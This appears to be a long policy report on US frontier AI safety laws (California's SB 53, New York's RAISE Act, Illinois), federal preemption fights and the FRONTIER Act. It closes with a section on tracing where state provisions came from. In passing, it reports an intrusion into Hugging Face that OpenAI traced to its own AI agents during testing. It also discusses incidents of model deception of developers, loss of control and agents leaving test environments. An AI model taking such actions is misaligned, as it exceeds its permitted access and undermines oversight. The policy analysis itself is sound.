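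The government's argument against Colorado would not apply here, because neither law regulates discrimination, but the free speech argument might. SB 53 requires companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk, which they could call compelled speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product. A model's release date qualifies, but a company's judgment about whether its model could contribute to mass casualties may not. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with the social network X against a state law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

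Another xAI case may show how far this reasoning extends to AI. The company sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge refused to suspend the law, and Jenner & Block reported in the spring of 2026 that the case was before the Ninth Circuit. If xAI wins, SB 53's publication duties will be easier to challenge. Incident reports are easier to defend because they go to the state in confidence and mainly describe events.

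### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the order's theory, a state that forces a model to replace a truthful answer with a false one breaks the federal ban on deception, so a company could not obey both the state law and the ban.

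EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission finishes its policy statement, it will only explain how the agency reads a statute, and a judge can read that statute differently. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, which gives judges less reason to adopt the agency's reading. Seven weeks before the vote, Colorado had also replaced the law that served as the main example.

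The theory has almost no bearing on frontier safety laws. SB 53 does not dictate a model's answers, and it bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Whether the safety bills provoked the push

Given the dates, it is hard to blame the frontier safety bills for putting every state AI law at risk. When the moratorium appeared in May 2025, Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and public computing, and New York had not yet passed the RAISE Act. Colorado had already enacted its AI law, and legislators across the country had introduced hundreds of other AI bills.

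Sponsors mostly gave general reasons. NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI* reports that Obernolte hoped Congress would pass a national law within "months, not years". According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), he told Nextgov/FCW that the moratorium was meant to stress the need for federal action before conflicting state laws multiplied. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican quoted by Fortune (2025), argued that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The number of state bills also came up often, usually given as about 1,000, as in Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

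Cruz defended the moratorium by citing China and rules against discrimination. Before the vote, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that removing it would "surrender the race for AI to China" and empower "DEI speech police". When he released a new legislative framework that September, he complained in prepared remarks of "often-conflicting state AI regulations" but did not name any (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*).

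Cruz's allies pointed to SB 1047 a year after its veto. *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, published by Digital Liberty, an advocacy group that supported his framework, cites the bill as an example of hasty state action because it would have made developers liable for harmful uses of their models.

By the end of 2025 the frontier laws were more plausibly a target. Trump signed his order ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. The order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information, and directed the FCC to consider a disclosure standard. Both instructions could apply to SB 53, but they could also apply to Colorado's act and California's training-data law, which required disclosures too. The White House's opposition to the Utah bill is clearer evidence that frontier laws were a target, since that bill was about frontier safety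 and came from a Republican.

Colorado's discrimination law was the administration's favourite example and the subject of its only court case. The campaign to block state AI laws therefore probably would have existed without the safety bills, although they probably added to it.

### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of a single national rule argue that following many different state rules is costly for companies. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave the example of some state online safety laws, which require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. He added that states could define AI products differently, and that small companies might leave states where compliance was too hard.

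Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Cruz that varying state laws give "more power" to large technology companies that can afford to comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same point about small businesses in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

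CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

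About 94% of the saving comes from predicted economic growth. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, a little under 1% of the total. Removing state laws would have that effect only if they were slowing AI adoption a great deal. If preemption speeds adoption by half as much as Wagener assumes, the part of the saving that comes from growth also halves.

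The $600 billion figure also covers every kind of state AI law. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. By November 2025, only California had enacted a frontier safety law, so blocking such laws can account for very little of the $600 billion.

Small companies have a real complaint about rules for chatbots or hiring software, which can apply to a business of any size. SB 53 and the RAISE Act should worry them much less, because the heavier duties in those laws start at $500 million in yearly revenue.

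The Center for American Progress replied that companies in most industries already deal with varying state laws, and that counting bills exaggerates the burden because most of them fail. It added that Congress would have no working examples to copy if states could not legislate. Fiefia also made that argument, calling states "laboratories of democracy", although he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

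Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, agreed with Schruers that a federal law could provide consistency. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. This would address Schruers's age-verification example while keeping rules that cause no conflict.

### Industry money

Preemption was a lobbying priority before it became an election issue. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, but the Senate removed it from the bill. In May 2026, CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, the state's broad AI law, but he signed it.

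In August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted a national AI framework instead of separate state rules. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for a US House seat in Manhattan.

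Attacking Bores could also discourage legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills. This effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. But Illinois passed SB 315 six months later with almost no opposition.

The industry spent money on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes preempting state laws without strong federal rules.

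Despite its spending, the campaign for preemption had achieved little in Congress by the end of November 2026. No ban on state AI laws had passed, and voters had just elected Democratic majorities in both chambers. The law firm briefing *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) attributes that result to concern about AI's harms, though voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats in a midterm under a Republican president.

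## Federal bills that adopt the state rules and limit the states

The 2025 moratorium offered the states nothing in return for their laws. In 2026 members of Congress proposed an exchange in which the federal government would adopt most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted, and the states would stop making their own rules on those subjects. The main bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter than the three state laws on several points, but its limits on the states have no end date and cover models that its safety duties do not.

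### From the White House framework to the June draft

Trump's December 2025 order asked White House officials to draft legislation for Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House also told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, which would have left any rules to existing agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group as calling the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

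A proposal from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium, would require large frontier developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the same exchange in the Great American AI Act, their discussion draft of 4 June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework and have licensed auditors check every six months that they follow it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands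 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States would keep their general laws and their authority over what happens once a model is deployed. The federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years.

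According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also had a whistleblower clause, which protected employees and independent contractors who reported "AI violations", meaning breaches of federal law related to AI. The clause would not have protected someone who reported a danger that broke no law, the case Toner and Saunders had raised in the Senate. But the draft would have made it a federal violation to ignore a published framework, so the clause would have protected far more reports than it would under current law.

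The White House was moving towards some oversight of frontier models. Days before the draft came out, Trump signed an order that, according to Mollenkamp, who covered the draft for Roll Call, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

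### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) traces it to the broader draft. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and a statement in the release from Lori Trahan's office called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

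| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Framework | Ten subjects, company sets the standard | The same, "in detail" | Nine subjects, with federal minimum requirements |
| Incidents reportable without injury | Some deception of the developer | The same | Also theft of weights and loss of control |
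| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit; assessment every six months for the largest |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
| Highest ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblower protection | For risk staff | None in the act | None |

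#### Three tiers of developer

Under the U.S. House text, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large frontier developer must also have a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the federal government. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must also hire a licensed verifier. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts roughly five companies in that category.

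The company in the earlier example, with 50,000 chips and $200 million in yearly revenue, escaped the heavier duties in California and New York. Renting those chips all year at $2 an hour each costs $876 million, so the company would pass $1 billion in spending within 14 months and then count as large under the FRONTIER Act. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI in three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill.

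The bill closes only part of the loophole that the LessWrong post credits it with closing. Under the June draft, a rich start-up with no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations. The bill would make it publish basic reports and disclose incidents to the government, but with less than $50 million in revenue it would need no framework or audit, even if it had spent $5 billion.

#### The framework and its checkers

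Large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, the same verbs as in SB 53. The list of required subjects is slightly shorter, with no separate entry for the safeguards a company applies to dangerous capabilities or for the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The first omission looks accidental, because a later entry requires developers to review "such mitigation".

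The larger change is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company promise very little in its framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but the paragraph of the bill that creates the framework duty does not mention them. Adding one sentence would make the requirements clearly binding.

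The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The verifier hired by a very large developer would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, based on whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

A test that requires only that a model's benefits outweigh its risks is looser than reasonable care. Suppose a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model passes even without a $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk. A prudent company would buy that safeguard, since it removes $5 billion of expected loss. A drafter could require both a favourable balance and every safeguard worth its cost.

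A very large developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each assessment and write down what it planned to do about any faults. The bill sets no specific penalty for leaving a fault unfixed, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may persuade more firms to enter a market that barely exists, but verifiers' main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing their licence.

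#### Incidents and penalties

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident starts from the states' list of four events and removes the injury requirement from two of them. Theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified whether or not it involved deception. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

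The bill does not define "loss of control", so officials might receive a report each time an agent left its test environment. The Under Secretary could issue regulations that treat serious and minor cases differently, but only in what the reports must contain.

Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, a point SB 53 does not specify. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion in revenue saved about $42 million by skipping a promised test. If a court treated the untested release as a continuing violation, the maximum fine would exceed that saving in six weeks. Penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers that hid incidents.

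The bill is weaker than the state laws on false statements to the public. It bans inaccuracies in transparency reports only when a developer makes them knowingly. Separate penalties cover false information in large developers' registrations and material misrepresentations in the assessment reports that very large developers send the Under Secretary. A careless false claim about catastrophic risk on a developer's website would violate SB 53 but none of these rules.

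#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed based on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison.

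No state law in force gives an official such power. A model could still stay on the market unless the government made a case against it, which is the reverse of the burden of proof Bengio proposed in 2023.

"Imminent" is also poorly defined. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a model with a small but real chance of causing mass deaths next year, because that chance exists now. A court would probably expect something more urgent, but ordinary court review would not be available until the final order.

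The same section would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other means. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but if the Commerce Secretary declined to act, no other federal official could.

#### The missing whistleblower section

The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's whistleblower section. An employee could still report an incident confidentially, because the reporting channel accepts submissions from the public. But nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her for it. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the deleted section the draft's best-thought-out provision and recommended restoring it.

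Obernolte supports whistleblower protection and sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act may omit such protection because of committee jurisdiction. His whistleblower bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee, which has not voted on it, and adding the same subject to the FRONTIER Act might have brought in a third committee.

### What Section 9 would take from the states

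Section 9(b) would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. It would exempt general laws, rules for AI users, protections for minors and states' own use of AI.

Trahan's summary names all three existing state laws as targets, so the sponsors plainly meant this provision to displace them. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a judge who starts from the text might give "new" its ordinary meaning and leave those laws in place. If Congress wants to displace them, deleting the word would be safer.

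If the clause does apply to existing laws, it would preempt most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could no longer require companies to publish their frameworks or report incidents to the state. New York would lose its incident reports and its power to write further reporting rules. It would probably also lose its disclosure statement, because Section 9 lists "registration" among the approvals a state may not require. Illinois would lose its audit requirement.

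SB 53's ban on retaliation would remain in force because it concerns how a company treats its staff, which is outside all three areas. New York's section 740 would also remain in force because it is a general law. The engineer in the earlier example who reported a skipped test would still be protected in California, since breaking a framework would now violate federal law. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit over Hugging Face relies on general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, so it could probably continue, except for any claim based on a breach of SB 53.

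Section 9 does not mention safety standards. The RAISE Act as passed barred unreasonably risky releases, and a ban like that, taken alone, would fall outside the section's three areas of disclosure, audits and incident reports. Section 9 could therefore block the milder duties a state had enacted while leaving it free to enact the stricter ban it had dropped. Companies would argue that such a ban upset the balance Congress had struck, and they might win. The June draft would have left less doubt because it covered state regulation of model development generally.

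#### Wider than the federal duties

The preemption clause, Section 9, covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Trahan's summary describes the clause as matching the functions the bill takes over, but it matches only their subjects. A state could not require safety disclosures from the maker of a small biological model that might help someone design a pathogen, even though the bill's duties would not apply to that model. Newsom cited the danger of small, specialised models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. The Under Secretary could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so the gap could grow.

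The state duties would also lapse before their federal replacements were due, because Section 9 would apply from the day the president signed the bill. If that were 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to open its channel for incident reports, and companies would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

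The introduced bill dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so preemption would be permanent. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told the panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection to the draft's limit applies with more force to the bill.

In exchange, state attorneys general who opted in would receive companies' reports and could sue for the federal penalties, which are far higher than California's. They would have to notify the federal government before suing, and a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

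### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not published the full text. According to the Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement.

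If a court compared each law as a whole, SB 53 would probably be preempted, because the federal bill has audits, emergency orders and larger fines. California could keep the parts of SB 53 that go further than the federal bill if the court compared the laws provision by provision. The table uses this second method and treats the July bill's duties as the minimum.

| State provision | Section 9 as introduced, if it reaches existing laws | Floor version |
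|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Displaced | Depends on the federal minimum requirements |
| California's 15-day incident report | Displaced | Displaced, as slower and narrower |
| New York's 72-hour incident report | Displaced | Probably displaced: same deadline, narrower definition |
| New York's disclosure statement | Probably displaced | Probably displaced: less frequent renewal, smaller daily fine |
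| Illinois's yearly audit | Displaced | Survives at least for companies outside the federal audit |
| New York's power to require more reporting | Displaced | Survives for stricter rules |
| Ban on careless misleading statements | Unclear | Survives |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Survives | Survives |
| A future ban on unreasonably risky releases | Outside the three areas, but open to challenge | Survives |

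A federal floor would save less of the existing state law than its supporters may expect, because the July bill is already stricter than the state laws on the main points. It would still let states respond when the federal rules fall behind. For example, a state could extend duties to specialised models or require companies to warn the victims of an incident.

Trahan's text could prevent many disputes by stating that courts must compare state and federal requirements individually, and that a state requirement survives if a company can obey it without breaking the federal one. Overlapping reports would be a modest burden, since the state laws already let officials accept an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of their own.

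### Who accepts the exchange

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signatories included Fiefia, a Republican. In February, the White House had written to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to his frontier bill.

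Governors have taken clearer positions on blocking state laws without replacing them than on limiting the states in exchange for a federal standard. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium in 2025. Illinois's JB Pritzker has called on Congress to pass legislation similar to his state's, but it is unclear whether he would give up Illinois's audits to get a national standard. Hochul based New York's law on California's partly to create a common benchmark among the leading technology states, so she could accept uniform rules more easily than a permanent federal limit.

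MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, as saying in June that any attempt to tie states' hands in protecting workers was "not acceptable". The draft did offer unions a rule that, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, would have required companies to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. The July bill narrowed preemption enough to leave most state employment law alone, but it dropped the layoff rule.

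Safety and consumer groups disagreed over the changes between the June draft and the July bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the draft's limits on the states "a generational mistake". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the legislation replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". According to Lori Trahan's office, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, backed the July bill once its preemption of state law covered only catastrophic risk.

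Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants harmonised rules and told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". A federal floor would set one minimum standard for his members, but states could still impose stricter rules.

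Obernolte has the same difficulty because he presented the bill as a single national standard, and a floor would let any state go beyond it. Two of the bill's other sponsors, the Republican Erin Houchin and the Democrat Scott Peters, have also argued against having fifty sets of rules. Moving to a floor would answer most of the states' objections, but Trahan could lose support in both parties by doing so.

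### The state of play after the elections

Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and also took the Senate, so Trahan's party will control the committees in January. The elections also raised the number of Democratic governors from 24 to 30. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The firm expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

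Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and she has a rival in her own party, Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu would reject a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, and he is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill with its own federal minimum standards. In June, he and his co-chairs on a House AI commission said the Great American AI Act could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

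Lieu also wants a vote on his AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. It covers systems offered to outside users and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test of models, including an unreleased one.

As of 2 December 2026, the date of the latest available report, neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act, the floor version existed only as an outline, and Obernolte had not publicly accepted it. A floor would be easier to pass in the new House than a ceiling, but it would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to block state AI laws.

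## Tracing a state provision back to its source

The state bills addressed many of the same issues as the Senate testimony, but that doesn't prove that legislators in California and New York took their provisions from it. AI companies, the White House and the European Union were publishing similar ideas in the same years. Four tests can help determine whether a provision was borrowed or is only similar.

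| Test | What supports a link | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The request came before the first draft of the provision | Other proposals may have come before it too |
| Shared wording | Both texts contain the same unusual phrase, number or mistake | Both drafters may have copied an older law |
| Shared people | Someone who made the request also drafted the provision or advised the drafters | Praising a finished bill is different from helping to write it |
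| Rival sources | Nothing else explains the provision as well | Drafters often use several sources at once |

Only timing can rule out a link by itself, because a request can't have inspired a text that a legislature had already approved.

A legislator's own account of copying a provision is strong evidence of its source. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Assembly member Alex Bores discussed an earlier New York law that limits employers' claims to inventions that employees make in their own time. He said he copied a California rule "exactly" so that companies would have no extra work, and that the tech industry then supported him. The evidence linking the Senate testimony to the state AI laws is much less direct.

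### How researchers compare bills

Researchers studying how laws spread between governments often look for shared wording. The LSE blog post *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* scored pairs of state laws from 0 to 1 using cosine similarity, a technique for detecting plagiarism. Whole passages of a 2011 Oklahoma law on the justifiable use of force matched a 2005 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes template laws for conservative state legislators.

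In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) searched for copied text in 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They split the bills into sentences, compared those of at least ten words, and scored each pair by how much editing it would take to turn one sentence into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or higher.

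The study used three templates: one from a civil rights group, one that the software company Workday had reportedly promoted, and one from ALEC. Twelve bills matched the civil rights template and four matched ALEC's. The results depend on the threshold for a match, and a Connecticut bill that a news investigation had linked to Workday's template fell below it. None of the templates concerns frontier models, so the study does not show where the state safety laws came from. The same method could show how much text SB 1047 shares with later bills.

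Comparing sentences also shows what a drafter left out. Pham and colleagues found that the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the civil rights template almost line by line but omits its chapter on data security.

Copying between states seems to be unusual for AI bills. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation on more than 600 state bills, found that similar text often comes from legislators reintroducing bills in their own state or filing duplicates in the same session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference abstract covering the same years, adds that the text states copy from each other is mostly definitions. Frontier AI legislation is an exception. New York replaced most of the RAISE Act with California's text. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk from mid-2025, Bores describes a Massachusetts bill as "basically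 an exact copy" of SB 1047.

Text comparison works less well on testimony, because witnesses describe ideas and rarely draft clauses. A bill can draw heavily on testimony without repeating any of its words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) makes the related point that different-looking bills can come from the same policy idea.

Shared wording doesn't show who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts the five-, eight- and ten-word phrases shared by official documents on AI in schools, but cautions that the counts don't indicate which document influenced which. To establish that, a researcher needs dates or a statement from the drafter.

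### The duty before release: partial evidence

Senator Scott Wiener first outlined California's duty in SB 294, which he announced in mid-September 2023, seven weeks after Bengio and Russell testified. It was an intent bill, which lets a legislator collect comments on an idea before writing the full text. As Wiener's office described it, developers above a computation threshold would test their most advanced models and give the state their plans for responding to signs of danger. A reviewing body would assess the plans and carry out audits.

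Based on the timing, the provision could therefore have come from the testimony or from the companies' White House commitments of July 2023, which included testing models before release.

#### Who helped to write it

Wiener said he had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia". The announcement names one group he consulted, the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit, wanted AI companies to have clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early and responding to them.

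When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, Bengio called it "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", according to Wiener's office. This is the best single piece of evidence for a link, because a Senate witness was comparing the bill with his own advice. But his statement doesn't show that he helped write the bill or that its drafters worked from his testimony.

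The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, probably had more influence on the text. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that its parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, set it up after inquiries from policymakers including Wiener. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article hostile to the bill, quotes Calvin and claims that the organisation and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name".

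A supporter's account, the Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 our side of the story*, partly agrees. It credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics, although it relies partly on anonymous sources and some of its details are guesses. It also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Neither account includes the early drafts or emails that could show who wrote what.

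Bengio, Russell and Amodei were connected to the sponsor before they testified, because all three had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ideas could have passed between the witnesses and the bill's sponsors without going through Congress.

#### Wording from the White House

Some of SB 1047's wording almost certainly came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. For example, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a spring 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives the bill's definition of a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second". Biden's order sets the same capacity, 10^20 operations a second, and uses nearly the same phrase, which two drafters would be very unlikely to write independently.

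The order also set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which SB 1047 and the later state laws adopted. A drafter following the EU's AI Act would have used 10^25. But the idea of a computation threshold predates the order. Bengio proposed one in July 2023, and Wiener's outline included one that September. The state laws may therefore have taken the idea from the scientists and only the number from the White House.

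SB 1047 leaves out the most distinctive parts of the testimony. It does not use Bengio's test of whether a system is "convincingly safe" and has no equivalent of Russell's list of forbidden behaviours.

#### The companies' promises and the EU code

Apart from the proposals in Congress, the companies' own promises are the strongest candidate for the source of a state provision. The outline of SB 294 would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling", and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a few days after Senator Scott Wiener announced the bill. In August 2024 Bengio and colleagues told California's leaders that large developers had already volunteered for many of SB 1047's measures. Bores described the RAISE Act's safety protocols as largely "in line with commitments" from the Biden years, and Wiener's office wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

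Both legislators had a political reason to say this, since companies find it harder to oppose a duty they have already accepted. Their claim is still plausible because several companies already had safety policies of the kind SB 53 requires.

The commitments and the testimony are partly linked. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses they had pointed out that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted to use the hearing to write enforceable laws. A state that turns a company's promise into a legal duty does part of what he and the witnesses wanted, even if the duty's content comes from the company.

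The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a less likely source. The EU published the final version in July 2025, a month after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, although drafts had circulated since the previous autumn. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited the code as proof that companies could follow rules like those in their bill. Wiener could have used the code for SB 53, because he added that bill's disclosure duties in the summer of 2025. But his office stressed that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans, while European law has them disclose the plans privately to a government agency.

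#### New York's sources

The RAISE Act's main source was SB 1047. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, which covers an early draft of the RAISE Act, identifies safety plans and outside audits as elements of the California bill. Bores told its reporter that he had made many changes in response to SB 1047's critics. In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations* (2025), he said that the companies had seen one or two drafts and that he took their feedback into account.

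The amended RAISE Act is less directly connected to the testimony. The Carnegie Endowment describes the New York law as adopting SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, which came from the experts Newsom appointed after his veto. Carnegie's president co-led that group, so Carnegie was describing an approach he had helped develop.

The evidence for a link is partial for SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed. The timing fits, Bengio saw SB 1047 as progress towards his own proposals, and the White House commitments contained nothing like the two bills' ban on unreasonably risky releases. The evidence is weak for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because those laws dropped the ban and the companies had already promised much of what remained.

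### Incident reporting: weak evidence

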